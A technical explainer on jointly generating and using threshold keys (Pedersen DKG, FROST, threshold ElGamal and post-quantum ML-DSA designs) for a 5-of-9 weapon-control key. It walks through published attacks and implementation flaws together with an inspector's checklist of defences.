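For a 5-of-9 quorum, each officeholder picks a random polynomial of degree 4, publishes five powers of g, and sends one subshare to each of the other eight. This makes 45 public values and 72 private messages. Each officeholder ends up with one share, however many people took part.

Pedersen requires n to be at least 2k − 1, so that the honest participants are a majority even if k − 1 cheat. For a quorum of five, nine officeholders is the minimum this allows. Even if four of them pool everything they saw during the run, they can't learn the key.

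Fedimint, a program now in use that lets a group of "guardians" jointly issue electronic cash, follows the same plan. Fedimint's *Distributed Key Generation* describes three rounds of messages for setting up a group. The guardians first publish hashes of their commitments, then reveal the commitments, and finally send and check subshares. No guardian ever has the whole key. Fedimint allows for fewer than a third of the guardians being faulty, so the quorum is larger than a bare majority, and a group of nine would need seven to act.

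Fedimint leaves out the complaint step. If any hash, commitment or subshare is wrong, the run stops and the guardians try again. The justification in its documentation is that the guardians know one another and generate the key only once. The same reasoning applies to nine officeholders who meet to create one key. They lose an afternoon if a run fails, and stopping is simpler than deciding mid-ceremony whom to exclude. But stopping also lets a single officeholder block the creation of the key.

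A few dishonest participants in Pedersen's protocol can slightly skew which key comes out. Gennaro, Jarecki and Krawczyk (2007) described this attack in *Secure Distributed Key Generation for Discrete-Log Based Cryptosystems*, but also showed that the protocol is good enough for making Schnorr signatures with a quorum.

### Signing an order without the whole key

Threshold operation lets the officeholders sign orders without rebuilding the key. To rebuild it, they would multiply each share by a weight that depends only on which holders take part, then add the results. Holder i's weight is the product of j / (j − i) over every other participating holder j. When holders 1 and 2 take part, the weights are 2 and −1, and their shares of 8 and 10 give the key as 2 × 8 − 10 = 6. When officeholders 1 to 5 sign an order, their weights are 5, −10, 10, −5 and 1. In threshold operation, each holder multiplies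 their own share by its weight and uses the result in their part of the signing calculation, and the holders combine only the finished parts.

FROST, the protocol that Connolly and colleagues specify, makes a Schnorr signature in this way. A coordinator, perhaps the clerk who drafted the order, passes messages between the signers.

First, each signer draws two random one-time numbers and sends the coordinator the matching powers of g. The coordinator then sends every signer the order and the full list of those powers. From these, each signer calculates a multiplier and uses it to blend the two one-time numbers into a single number rᵢ. The blending ties rᵢ to this order and this group of signers, and it blocks forgery attacks that worked against earlier schemes. Everyone can calculate the matching power Rᵢ = g^rᵢ, and the product of these is R, the first half of the signature. A hash of R,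 the public key and the order gives the number c. Each signer returns

zᵢ = rᵢ + c × (weight) × (share),

and the coordinator adds these up to get z, the second half.

Suppose holders 1 and 2 sign an order, that r₁ is 4 and r₂ is 9, and that c comes out as 5.

| | Holder 1 | Holder 2 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time number | 4 | 9 | never calculated |
| Matching power of 2, modulo 23 | 16 | 6 | R = 16 × 6 = 4 |
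| Weight × share, modulo 11 | 2 × 8 = 5 | −1 × 10 = 1 | never calculated |
| Part of the signature, modulo 11 | 4 + 5 × 5 = 7 | 9 + 5 × 1 = 3 | z = 7 + 3 = 10 |

The signature is the pair (4, 10). The lock has the public key, 18, and itself computes c = 5 from the order. It then checks that g^z equals R × 18^c. Modulo 23, the left side is 2^10 = 12 and the right side is 4 × 18^5 = 4 × 3 = 12, so the signature is valid. A single signer with the key 6 and the one-time number 2 would have produced the same pair, because 2 + 5 × 6 = 32, which is 10 modulo 11.

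Neither holder learns the other's share. The coordinator sees the parts 7 and 3, but each part mixes a share with a one-time number that only its holder knows. Connolly and colleagues therefore do not trust the coordinator with any private information. The signers' messages can travel over a public network as long as everyone can verify who sent them, so the officeholders could sign from nine different buildings. They can also do without a coordinator by sending their messages directly to one another.

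Anyone who can predict the one-time random number used in a signature can calculate the key, a weakness already on the inspector's list. In FROST, each signer's computer produces each one-time number by hashing 32 fresh random bytes together with the signer's share, so someone who could predict the bytes but did not know the share would still not know the number. This helps against a poor random number generator but not against a dishonest programmer, who could omit the hash. The signer must also delete the one-time numbers after use, because using them twice can expose the share.

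Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers check a message's contents before signing, because otherwise the coordinator can get a signature on anything. For a force-gating key, each officeholder's own device should display the place, the time limit and the serial number, and it should calculate c from the displayed text. If the device accepted a ready-made c from the clerk, the officeholder might approve one order on the screen and sign another.

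### Decrypting a file without the whole key

The equivalent for a decryption gate is older. Desmedt and Frankel (1990), in *Threshold cryptosystems*, showed how a quorum can decrypt a message under the ElGamal system, which uses the same kind of key pair. Suppose a technician wants to encrypt a data key, which in this small example is the number 13. The technician draws a random number, say 4, and calculates two values modulo 23:

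- 2^4 = 16, which is a clue for the keyholders
- 13 × 18^4 = 13 × 4 = 52, which is 6 and hides the data key.

To recover the data key, the holders need the masking factor, 18^4 = 4. Someone with the whole private key could calculate it as 16^6. Holders 1 and 2 each raise the clue, 16, to the power of their own share. Holder 1 gets 16^8 = 12, and holder 2 gets 16^10 = 13. They send these partial results to the person they chose to combine them.

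That person applies the weights, 2 and −1, as exponents. The square of 12 is 144, which is 6 modulo 23. Dividing by 13 is the same as multiplying by 16, because 13 × 16 = 208, which is 1 modulo 23. The masking factor is therefore 6 × 16 = 96, which is 4 modulo 23. Dividing the hidden value, 6, by 4 modulo 23 gives 13, the data key.

The partial results do not reveal the shares, for the same reason that a public key does not reveal a private one. Whoever combines the partial results still obtains the data key, so that person is on the inspector's list. Pedersen conceded that this step needed a trusted party, although one who never learns the private key.

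### Why nobody should put the key together

Desmedt and Frankel developed their method so that keyholders would not have to pool their shares each time they used the key. Whoever receives the pooled shares can keep a copy, and then has the same power as a dishonest dealer. The officeholders would lose the whole benefit of creating the key together, and this might happen during what they thought was a routine test.

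Desmedt and Frankel thought this "would be terrible" with public keys in particular, because a public key is harder to replace than an ordinary shared key. Replacing the public key in a signing gate means reaching every lock, and some locks may be deployed or held by the person with the copy.

Their own scheme still had a dealer, who chose the key and gave out the shares, after which "the center can blow itself up". Pedersen's protocol removes the dealer. The officeholders need both methods, his to create the key and theirs to use it, so that the key never exists in one place at either stage.

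They also need a way to test a new key, since ministry staff gave testing as the reason for rebuilding the old one. They can do this with threshold signatures. Five officeholders sign a test message that no lock would accept as an order, and anyone can verify the result with the public key. The other four then do the same with one of the first five, so the two signatures test all nine shares. If a signature fails, the coordinator can find the faulty part without seeing any share, by comparing each signer's part with the public value of that signer's share. In the example, holder 1's part was 7 and the public value of the share was 3. The part is valid if 2^7 equals 16 × 3^(5 × 2), and both sides are 13.

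Repairing or replacing equipment does not require the whole key either. An officeholder who replaces a computer can copy their share to the new one and erase it from the old one, without involving the other eight officeholders.

Officeholders cannot yet follow an official standard for creating a key jointly. The FROST specification, written by a research group, is not a standard. It describes only how a trusted dealer creates keys and leaves joint creation to other documents. NIST is gathering proposals for threshold signing, decryption and key generation through the call by Brandão and Peralta, and scheduled 24 preview talks on them for September and October 2026. Until that process produces recommendations, a state that wants a jointly created key has to choose among published protocols and have its own experts examine the software.

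## How dishonest participants can spoil the run, and the checks that stop them

Pedersen's protocol produces a sound key if all nine officeholders follow it. A dishonest officeholder, or an intruder who controls an honest one's computer, can depart from it in several ways. Some departures make the run fail visibly, but others let it finish with nine plausible shares and a valid public key. An inspector can find those departures only in the record of what each participant sent and when.

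### Steering which key comes out

The attack that Gennaro and colleagues described for skewing the key needs only two dishonest participants. It works on versions of the protocol that continue after a complaint, where the group disqualifies any holder who receives more than t complaints and drops that holder's contribution.

In a 5-of-9 run t is 4, so it takes five complaints to remove someone. Suppose holders 1 and 2 want an odd public key. Holder 1 sends bad subshares to four honest holders, who all complain. By then all nine contributions are public, so the two cheats can multiply them together to see what the key would be. If it is odd, holder 1 answers the complaints by publishing correct subshares, and the run continues. If it is even, holder 2 adds a fifth complaint. The group then removes holder 1, and the key becomes the product of the other eight contributions, which is odd about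 half the time. The cheats therefore get an odd key with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. In the small example modulo 23, if all the contributions multiply to 18 and holder 1's is 6, removing it leaves 3, because 3 × 6 = 18.

The seals in the protocol's first step stop holder 1 from changing a contribution after seeing the others, but they do not stop holder 1 from withdrawing it. Four cheating holders who can each arrange their own removal can choose among sixteen possible keys.

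The cheats still don't learn the private key, because it contains random contributions from honest holders. But the attack undermines any security proof that assumes every key was equally likely. The finished key shows no trace of the attack, since an odd public key is ordinary. The only sign is a complaint or withdrawal after the contributions are public.

The repair that Gennaro and colleagues proposed hides every contribution until the group has settled who is taking part. Each holder draws a second random polynomial alongside the first and publishes commitments of the form

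g^a × h^b (mod p),

where a is a coefficient of the first polynomial, b is the matching coefficient of the second, and h is another agreed number. The second polynomial acts as a mask. With g = 2 and h = 3 modulo 23, a contribution of 3 with a mask of 5 gives 8 × 13 = 104, which is 12. A contribution of 4 with a mask of 9 also gives 12, and so does every other contribution with the right mask. Seeing the 12 therefore does not help the cheats decide whether to withdraw.

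The holders exchange subshares of both polynomials, check them against the masked commitments and deal with any complaints. Each holder publishes the unmasked values g^a only after these steps, and everyone calculates the public key from those values. A holder who refuses to publish, or publishes values that do not match, gains nothing, because the honest holders already have enough of that holder's subshares to rebuild the polynomial and add the contribution themselves.

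The repair works only if nobody knows which power of g equals h. Anyone who knew could open the same commitment as either a 3 or a 4 and choose between them late in the run. In the small example, it is easy to see that 3 is 2^8. With full-sized numbers, designers can derive h by hashing a published phrase, so that an inspector can repeat the calculation.

Threshold Schnorr signatures can do without the repair because, roughly, anyone who could forge signatures under one of the slightly skewed keys could also solve the discrete logarithm problem. The proof is looser, so the unrepaired protocol needs larger numbers and slower calculations to match the proven security of the repaired one, though it takes fewer messages. A signing gate can therefore use either protocol, but a decryption gate that uses ElGamal should use the repaired one because ElGamal decryption rests on a different assumption.

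### How a high quorum can let a few people take the whole key

Raising the quorum from five to seven can make an attack easier while the key is being made, though a cautious designer might do it because seven people are harder to corrupt. *Rogue Key Attack on Gennaro et al. DKG*, by Baird at the blockchain software auditing firm Sigma Prime, describes how a group much smaller than the quorum can choose the private key outright.

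The attack works when holders publish their commitments without sealing them first, because a cheat can then wait to see everyone else's before choosing its own. The smallest case is a 2-of-2 key. Working modulo 23 again, the honest holder 1 has the line 3 + 4z and publishes 8 and 16. Holder 2 waits for these numbers and then chooses 9 as the private key, which makes the public key 2^9 = 6. Since 8 × 18 = 144, which is 6 modulo 23, holder 2 publishes 18 as its contribution. With full-sized numbers, holder 2 would not know the exponent of its own contribution, because that exponent depends on holder 1's secret.

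Holder 2 still has to send a subshare that passes holder 1's check, so it picks the subshare first, say 3, and then finds a commitment to match. The check requires 18 times the commitment to the slope to equal 2^3 = 8. Holder 2 publishes 3 as that commitment, because 18 × 3 = 54, which reduces to 8. Holder 1 finds nothing wrong. Both holders accept 6 as their shared public key, but only holder 2 knows that the private key is 9.

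The cheats can use the same attack when there are more holders. A polynomial of degree t has t + 1 coefficients. The cheats' choice of key fixes one, and they can adjust the other t to fit t subshares chosen in advance. Only the honest holders' subshares need to fit, because dishonest holders won't report bad ones. The attack therefore fails if t + 1 or more honest holders check their subshares.

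Baird puts the number of colluders needed at n − t + 1, which for a 7-of-9 key, where t is 6, is four. In fact three are enough. Suppose that holders 1 to 6 are honest, and call the sum of every contribution except the lead cheat's S. The lead cheat uses

f(z) = v(z) − S × (1 − z)(1 − z/2)(1 − z/3)(1 − z/4)(1 − z/5)(1 − z/6),

where v is a polynomial of degree 6 that the cheat picks. For each honest holder one of the brackets is zero, so the subshare is just v(j), which the cheat knows. At z = 0 every bracket is 1, so the cheat's contribution is v(0) − S and the private key comes to v(0). The cheat does not know S but can calculate the commitments anyway, because g^S is the product of the other public contributions. The polynomial has degree 6, exactly as the protocol requires. Baird's construction has z − S in place of −S, and the unnecessary z uses up one degree, which is why his count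 is one too high. His formula would also require both holders to collude in the 2-of-2 example, where one managed alone.

The correct minimum is therefore n − t colluders. For nine holders it works out as follows:

| Quorum | t | Colluders who can take the key during an unprotected run | Holders who can use the key legitimately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 of 9 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| 7 of 9 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
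| 8 of 9 | 7 | 2 | 8 |
| 9 of 9 | 8 | 1 | 9 |

In a 5-of-9 run the attack takes five colluders, who could use the key together anyway. Pedersen's condition that n be at least 2k − 1 ensures this. Baird shows that with a higher quorum the same attack also works on the protocol repaired to prevent bias. Gennaro and colleagues had ruled out such quorums by requiring t to be less than n/2.

Baird reports that the problem was first discovered in drand, a network that publishes random numbers. Its developers had wanted a quorum above half, and they responded by lowering the quorum closer to half. Dfinity, a blockchain project, allows larger quorums but caps them at n − f, where f is the number of dishonest nodes it is built to withstand. Under that cap, the attack requires at least f + 1 colluders.

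A state that insists on seven of nine can still protect the run by having every participant publish a hash of their commitments before seeing anyone else's. Baird recommends this, and Pedersen's first step and Fedimint both do it. In the 2-of-2 example, holder 2 would have had to fix a contribution before learning that the other one was 8.

Participants can also prove that they know their own contributions. Each signs a message using its contribution xᵢ as the private key, and the others verify the signature against g^xᵢ. Holder 2 could not have done this, because it did not know the exponent that produces 18. The signed message should name the participant and the run, since otherwise a cheat could replay someone else's proof. Binance's signing library, which many other projects copied, once omitted this information.

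A test signature after the run can expose the theft, because the colluders know the key but not their own shares. In the 7-of-9 case, only the six honest holders have working shares, so any seven signers include at least one colluder, whose part of the signature will not match the public value of that person's share. Someone other than the colluders has to check for this mismatch, because a colluder acting as coordinator could otherwise discard the parts and sign with the whole key. A test decryption is weaker evidence, because a colluder who knows the key and sees the six honest partial results can calculate the missing seventh.

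### Software that leaves out a check

Honest participants with carelessly written software are also vulnerable. While reviewing the code of the company Chainflip, Trail of Bits noticed an unusual precaution against the combined polynomial having too low a degree, which would let too small a group use the key. The reviewers then wondered what would happen if one participant's polynomial had too high a degree. Ten other codebases accepted such a polynomial.

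Suppose that, in the three-person run that produced the key 6, holder 1 uses 3 + 4z + z² instead of 3 + 4z and publishes a third commitment, 2, for the extra term. Holder 3 receives the subshare 2. If the software uses every commitment it receives, it compares 2^2 = 4 with 8 × 16^3 × 2^9, which is also 4, and accepts. The public key is still 18, but the combined polynomial is now 6 + 2z + z² and the shares are 9, 3 and 10.

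| Holders who try to use the key | Key they get |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 4 |
| 1 and 3 | 3 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 6 |

Holder 1 has turned a 2-of-3 key into a 3-of-3 key and can now veto its use. With a polynomial of degree 3 or more, even all three holders together could not use the key. Max He, writing for Safeheron, one of the affected vendors, acknowledges in *Security Analysis of DKG Threshold Raising Vulnerability* that in extreme cases nobody can rebuild the key.

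The fault appears when a quorum of the intended size tries to sign and fails. Trail of Bits warns that software may then blame honest participants. In the example, a program that kept only the first two commitments would still calculate holder 3's public value as 2. But holder 3's share is now 10 and 2^10 is 12, so the program would report holder 3 as the cheat.

If a brand-new key fails its test, the group only has to run key generation again. A fault does more damage when the group is moving a working key to new shares, because the holders may erase the old shares before they discover that the new ones are useless. If no quorum can use a force-gating key, the system at least stays locked. But there is then pressure for an emergency replacement, and a technician who makes one in a hurry becomes a trusted dealer.

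To prevent this, the software must check that every participant publishes exactly t + 1 commitments, and stop if anyone does not. Trail of Bits reported the fault in January 2024 to the maintainers of all ten codebases, which included FROST's reference implementation and the Zcash Foundation's version. Eight eventually acknowledged the report, and four said they had fixed the fault or would do so.

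Software can also accept a quorum that is too low. According to *CVE-2025-58359* (2025), an entry in OSV's public database of software flaws, two releases of the Zcash Foundation's FROST library let a group refresh its shares with a smaller quorum than the original, which reduced the group's security. An inspector should therefore check the quorum on all nine computers against the written plan, at the first run and at every later change of shares.

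A fault that Trail of Bits found in 2021 gives one participant the whole key. Since a polynomial's value at zero is the secret itself, no holder may have the number zero. Some programs let participants choose their own numbers and checked only that the choice was not literally 0. But arithmetic in the exponents wraps round at q, which in the small example is 11. A participant who asks to be number 11 passes the check and receives

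f(11) = 6 + 2 × 11 = 28,

which is 6 modulo 11. In a joint run, every honest holder would unknowingly send this participant their entire contribution, and the participant would only have to add them up.

Trail of Bits' *Disclosing Shamir's Secret Sharing vulnerabilities and announcing ZKDocs* lists six affected libraries. Two participants whose numbers differ by q, such as 1 and 12 here, cause a related problem. Computing the signing weights requires dividing by the difference between their numbers, which is zero modulo 11, so the affected programs crashed. Five of the projects released fixes within two months of the first report, although Binance and Swingby each needed another patch for a subsequent bug. The sixth, Clover Network, did not reply.

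A raised quorum eventually causes a failure that somebody notices, but the zero-index fault does not. All the subshares pass their checks and the test signatures verify, while the thief secretly holds an exact copy of the key. The evidence is in the public list of participant numbers. Software should reduce each number modulo q before rejecting zeros and duplicates. Nine officeholders have no need to choose their own numbers, so the plan can assign them 1 to 9.

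Trail of Bits blamed the 2021 faults on a lack of guidance for programmers, who could find little about Feldman's scheme beyond his original paper and an encyclopedia entry. ZenGo X patched the zero-index fault in 2021 but was still on the 2024 list, for accepting polynomials of the wrong length.

### Making sure that everyone saw the same run

All these checks assume that each participant publishes one set of commitments for everybody. If each participant instead sends eight separate messages, a cheat can send different versions to different people. In *The Key to FROST*, Nick, Bickers and Ruffing call agreement the core challenge of creating a key jointly. The participants have to agree on the public key and on whether the run succeeded. The paper reports that several FROST implementations leave reaching agreement to whoever uses the library, often without making clear what kind of agreement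 the protocol needs.

Disagreement about whether the run succeeded can be as harmful as disagreement about the key. If a dishonest officeholder persuades four colleagues that the run failed, they may erase their shares. The cheat and the other four honest officeholders then hold the only five shares left, so every future order needs the cheat's consent.

The usual defence is for every participant to sign the full record of public messages and accept the key only after seeing matching signatures from all the others. Nine people in one room can also compare a hash of the record by reading it aloud. Nick and Ruffing are developing ChillDKG, a key-creation protocol with agreement built in. Ruffing (2024), in *BIP Draft*, reported that they had fixed a vulnerability in which the signature confirming agreement did not cover the entire message. The same revision added an investigation phase to work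 out who caused a failed run.

### Choosing between a run that always finishes and one that anyone can stop

Better protocols can remove some of these weaknesses but not all of them at once. Katz proved in *Round-Optimal Fully Secure Distributed Key Generation* that no protocol with a single round of messages can prevent bias, whatever the participants set up beforehand and even if only one is dishonest.

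In Katz's proof, the cheat waits for everyone else's messages, works out the resulting key, and draws new random numbers if the result is unwelcome. To show that this works against any one-round protocol, Katz considers a yes-or-no property of the key, such as whether it is odd, that holds half the time. In two independent runs with nine participants, the results differ with probability 1/2. Replacing the participants' random numbers one person at a time turns the first run into the second. If the two results differ, at least one replacement must have changed the result, so for at least one of the nine people, a fresh draw changes it with probability at least 1/18. Half of those changes favor the cheat, so that person can raise the probability of the result they want from 1/2 to at least 1/2 + 1/36.

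A cheat can achieve at least that against any such protocol. Where the key is a simple sum of contributions, one fresh draw raises the cheat's chance of success to 3/4, and ten raise it above 99.9%.

Two rounds are enough to prevent bias. In one of Katz's protocols, participants first publish encrypted subshares with proofs that the subshares are correctly formed. This fixes the key before anyone can calculate it. In the second round they publish the values needed to work out the public key, and the honest participants can do this without the others. The shortest earlier explicit protocol he knew of that achieved the same was the repair by Gennaro and colleagues, which takes six rounds. The difference matters little to nine officeholders who meet once, though it does matter to a company that creates keys all day over a network.

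Katz also notes that a protocol that prevents bias and is certain to finish needs an honest majority, however many rounds it uses. This follows from Richard Cleve's theorem about tossing a coin by exchanging messages, because a group that could create an unbiased key could use the key's last bit as a fair coin. In any exchange, someone can predict the result first. If that person dislikes it and leaves, the others must either give up or produce a result that may be different. An honest majority avoids this problem because it holds enough subshares to finish the original calculation. *Adaptively Secure, Universally Composable Distributed Generation of Discrete-Logarithm Based Keys*, a conference paper from IBM Research, presents a protocol that guarantees a result in three rounds even if the attacker chooses whom to corrupt during the run, but it also assumes an honest majority.

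A state therefore has to decide what the protocol should do when someone misbehaves. One option is to exclude the cheat and carry on. This works for a 5-of-9 key with up to four dishonest officeholders, and no single officeholder can block the run. It is impossible for a 7-of-9 key meant to withstand six dishonest officeholders.

The protocol can instead stop at the first fault, as Fedimint does, but then any one participant can block the key. Combined with seals and proofs of knowledge, stopping also protects keys with higher quorums. However, it brings back some bias, because the last person to open a seal can calculate the public key before the others and refuse to open it if the key is unwelcome. If one rerun is allowed, that person can get the last bit they want with probability 3/4, and with four reruns the probability is 31/32. Katz describes two ways to limit the harm. The protocol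 can force a cheat to decide whether to stop before learning the key, or it can guarantee that the honest participants identify at least one person responsible.

For nine officeholders, stopping is probably the better choice. The state picked them to represent different institutions, so a run that finishes after excluding the judge does not produce the key the state intended. The culprit is in the room, and a small bias does not matter for Schnorr signatures. The danger is that an officeholder keeps stopping the run because their institution prefers the old arrangement. The rules should say in advance who investigates a failure, how many reruns are allowed and who replaces a participant who causes one. They should also forbid falling back on a key made by a technician.

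### An inspector's checklist for the run

The numbers below are for a 5-of-9 key.

| Stage | What to check | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Before | All nine computers show n = 9, k = 5 and t = 4, and n is at least 2k − 1 | Colluders taking the key; a wrong quorum |
| Before | The plan assigns participant numbers 1 to 9 | The zero-index fault; crashes from duplicate numbers |
| Before | In a rehearsal, the software rejects a sixth commitment, a participant number equal to q, and two numbers that differ by q | Missing checks in the software |
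| Before | If the protocol uses a second base h, the inspector can recalculate it from a published phrase | Commitments that their maker can open in two ways |
| Before | Written rules cover failures, reruns and replacements, and rule out a dealer | Blocked runs; a hasty return to the old method |
| During | All nine seals are on record before anyone opens one | Contributions chosen after seeing the others |
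| During | Each participant's proof of knowledge verifies and names that participant and this run | Contributions calculated from other people's; replayed proofs |
| During | Each participant publishes exactly five commitments, 45 in all | A secretly raised quorum |
| During | The participants complete all 72 subshare checks, and the log gives the time and signed evidence for each complaint | Bad subshares; false accusations |
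| During | The run stops, and an investigation begins, if anyone withdraws or complains after the contributions are public | Bias |
| After | All nine sign the same complete record, and the inspector recalculates the public key from it | Different messages to different people |
| After | Two test signatures cover all nine shares, and the inspector compares each signer's part with the public value of that signer's share | Unusable shares; colluders who know the key but not their shares |
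| After | Nobody loads the new public key into a lock or erases any old shares until the tests succeed | A key that no quorum can use |

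## Choosing an algorithm whose keys can be made jointly

Pedersen's protocol works because discrete-log private keys can be added together to make another valid key. The private key can be any number below q, and the sum of nine random numbers modulo q is equally likely to be any of them. Most current systems use elliptic curves instead of powers modulo a prime, but their private keys can be added in the same way. A large quantum computer could calculate the private key from the public key in either kind of system.

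Brandão and Peralta report that NIST plans to disallow its quantum-vulnerable signature and public-key encryption standards by 2035. A weapon bought today might still be in service then. One reason to prefer NIST's newer post-quantum standards is that NIST chose them to withstand quantum computers.

A signing gate can switch to a quantum-resistant algorithm later, as long as its locks get new public keys before a quantum computer can break the old ones. A decryption gate needs a quantum-resistant key from the start, because someone could copy the encrypted file now and decrypt it once such a computer exists.

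### Why short secrets do not simply add up

NIST's main post-quantum signature standard is ML-DSA, which belongs to a family of methods based on lattices. A small example shows how its keys work. Take the secret numbers 2 and −1 and mix them with public random numbers, modulo 101:

17 × 2 + 42 × (−1) = −8, which wraps round to 93

68 × 2 + 5 × (−1) = 131, which wraps round to 30.

Anyone who saw 93 and 30 could recover the secrets with school algebra. Multiplying the first equation by 4 and subtracting the second leaves 62y = 39, and only y = −1 satisfies that modulo 101. ML-DSA therefore adds a small secret error to each result. With errors of 1 and −2, the published results are 94 and 28, and the same algebra gives the wrong answer, y = 61. An attacker has to search for secrets and errors that are all small, and nobody knows a practical way to do this at full size, even with a quantum computer.

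At the middle of ML-DSA's three security levels, a private key contains 2,816 such numbers, counting the errors. Each lies between −4 and 4, while the arithmetic wraps round at 8,380,417. The secrets have to be this short because of how signing works. A signature includes the numbers

z = y + c·s,

where s is the part of the private key without the errors, y is a set of one-time random numbers between about −524,000 and 524,000, and c is a challenge calculated from the order. Multiplying by c shifts each number by at most 49 × 4 = 196. If any number in z lands within 196 of the edge of the range, the signer discards the attempt and starts again, because numbers near the edge would give away something about s.

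If nine officeholders each contributed numbers from −4 to 4 and added them up, a total could be as large as 36. That total could shift z by 1,764, far more than the margin allows, and signatures would leak information about the key. The arithmetic would not bring the totals back into range, because it wraps at 8,380,417 and they would have to wrap at 9.

Smaller contributions do not help either. Nine people who each pick −1, 0 or 1 can still reach 9. Four people would stay within the limit, but their totals would be unevenly spread:

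| Total | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chances in 81 when four people add −1, 0 or 1 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 16 | 19 | 16 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Chances in 81 under the standard | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Colluders would also learn too much, because three of the four could pool their contributions and narrow each secret number from nine possible values to three. With discrete-log keys, one honest contribution hides the total completely.

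### Drawing the secrets jointly with Quorus and TALUS

Kao and Chang (2026), in *TALUS*, avoid adding contributions. For key creation they adopt a method from Quorus, another design for signing with ML-DSA as a quorum, in which the holders draw each secret number together:

1. The holders agree on a random public seed, from which everyone calculates the same public numbers for the mixing step.
2. For each secret number, their computers jointly draw a whole number from 0 to 15 that nobody sees. Each computer has a share of the number and of its four binary digits.
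3. The computers jointly compare the hidden digits with 9 and reveal only whether the number is smaller. If not, they discard it and draw again. If so, they subtract 4, which gives a value from −4 to 4 with every value equally likely.
4. Each holder mixes their own shares with the public numbers. This needs no messages, and it gives each of them a share of the results.
5. The holders combine those shares to reveal the results, with the errors already included, and round them to get the public key.

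The public key has the standard format, so a lock can use ordinary ML-DSA software. An ordinary signer derives its 2,816 secret numbers by hashing a seed, but hashing a seed that nobody may see takes a lot of computation. NIST's call allows protocols to draw the numbers directly instead. Each draw succeeds nine times in sixteen, so generating all the numbers takes about 5,000 draws.

Comparing hidden digits involves multiplying hidden numbers. If two numbers are shared with polynomials of degree t, the products of the shares lie on a polynomial of degree 2t, which takes 2t + 1 holders to determine. A 5-of-9 key (t = 4) therefore needs all nine officeholders to take part, and no more than four may be dishonest. A 7-of-9 key (t = 6) would need 13 holders, so a state that requires seven of nine cannot create an ML-DSA key this way.

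The protocol also checks that each hidden number matches its digits. A cheat has about a one in a trillion chance of getting past this check, which would make a secret number off by an amount the cheat knows. Kao and Chang argue that this would not reveal the other secrets or make forgery easier. Their proof for key creation is a sketch, and they leave the full proof that key creation combines safely with signing to a longer version of the paper.

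### What attacks on TALUS mean for an inspector

An earlier version of TALUS borrowed Feldman's check from discrete-log keys. Each holder published the result of mixing their shares with the public numbers, without adding errors. Niot (2026) pointed out in *Key-Recovery Attacks on TALUS* that anyone who saw these values could recover every share using the algebra in the example above. The current version publishes only the combined results, with the errors included.

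The inspector loses some checks with an ML-DSA key made this way. There are no 45 commitments to count, and no public value for each share to test a signer's part against. The holders can tell when a test signature is invalid, but they cannot yet use TALUS to identify who sent the bad part.

TALUS also limits how many orders a key can sign. It finishes signing in two rounds of messages by leaving out a step of ordinary ML-DSA that stops signatures from leaking information about the errors. Niot estimated that an attacker could recover the errors from a few hundred million signatures, and probably from far fewer with better methods. Kao and Chang now require a new key after roughly 8,000 to 16,000 signatures, depending on the security level. At ten orders a day, 16,000 signatures would last a little over four years. All nine officeholders would then have to meet again, and someone would have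 to replace the public key in every lock.

Quorus has its own signing method, which avoids this limit but takes 16 to 29 rounds of messages. That is slow for a busy server but probably fast enough for nine officeholders who sign a few orders a day.

*A Key-Recovery Attack on TALUS-MPC in TALUS v4* (Jo, August 2026) described another flaw. For a 5-of-9 key, the attacker controls the coordinator and four officeholders. The coordinator asks one honest officeholder to complete the quorum for one order and a different honest officeholder to complete it for a second order, while reusing the same one-time numbers y. Subtracting one signature from the other cancels y and exposes the key. The current version of TALUS blocks this attack by giving the pieces of each y to only one named quorum. But Jo's paper came only about five weeks after Niot's, so it would be rash to use the design to control a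 weapon before other researchers have examined it for longer.

### Jointly made nonces with a dealer's key

The title of *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (Kao, 2026), an earlier design with the same lead author as TALUS, could mislead a buyer. "DKG" stands for distributed key generation, but the holders jointly generate the nonce, another name for the one-time random numbers y. The private key comes from a trusted dealer or from a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor that creates the key and hands out the shares.

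Kao offers three versions, all of which start with a key made by a dealer. One uses an enclave to coordinate signing, another relies on two computers, at least one of which must be honest, and the third needs no trusted hardware to sign. The third can resist forgery even if most of the signers are dishonest, whereas Quorus and the hardware-free version of TALUS need an honest majority. For the nine officeholders, that advantage doesn't justify using a dealer, because the ministry technician could still keep the whole key.

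Kao considered removing the dealer. Feldman's commitments would show that the shares were consistent, but not that the secret behind them was short. Each participant would have to prove that without revealing the secret. Kao judged the known proofs too inefficient and left the problem open. Quorus avoids this problem because participants never choose a contribution that could be too long.

Another approach splits the key into short pieces and gives each piece to several holders. *Mithril* (Niot, 2026) explains that each holder can then decide alone whether to discard a signing attempt, which avoids a computationally intensive joint calculation. The method supports joint key creation, but the underlying scheme, from *Efficient Threshold ML-DSA* (Celi, del Pino and colleagues, 2026), handles at most six parties, too few for the nine officeholders.

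### Signing gates that avoid the problem

A signing gate can avoid these designs if the lock stores nine ordinary ML-DSA public keys and accepts an order that carries valid signatures from any five of them. Each officeholder creates their own key, so there is no dealer and no new protocol to trust. However, an order carries five signatures of about 3.3 kilobytes each, and every lock needs an update when an officeholder replaces a key.

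If the state wants a single shared key, the lock can require two signatures on each order, one made with a jointly created Schnorr key and one with ML-DSA. Brandão and Peralta note that the 2035 plan does not rule out such hybrids, which stay secure as long as either part does. To forge an order, someone with a hidden copy of the ML-DSA key would also have to break the Schnorr key, and someone who broke the Schnorr key with a quantum computer would still need the ML-DSA key.

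### Keys for a decryption gate

For encryption, ML-KEM is the post-quantum standard to consider. It lets a sender use a public key to pass a random secret key to the recipient. Its core is a lattice encryption method that a quorum could run. But after decrypting, the recipient has to encrypt the result again and compare it with what arrived, to catch altered messages sent to learn about the private key. A quorum would have to do this by hashing values that none of its members may see, which Brandão and Peralta call "impractically expensive". NIST approves the core method only as part of ML-KEM, so a quorum that skipped the comparison would not be following the standard.

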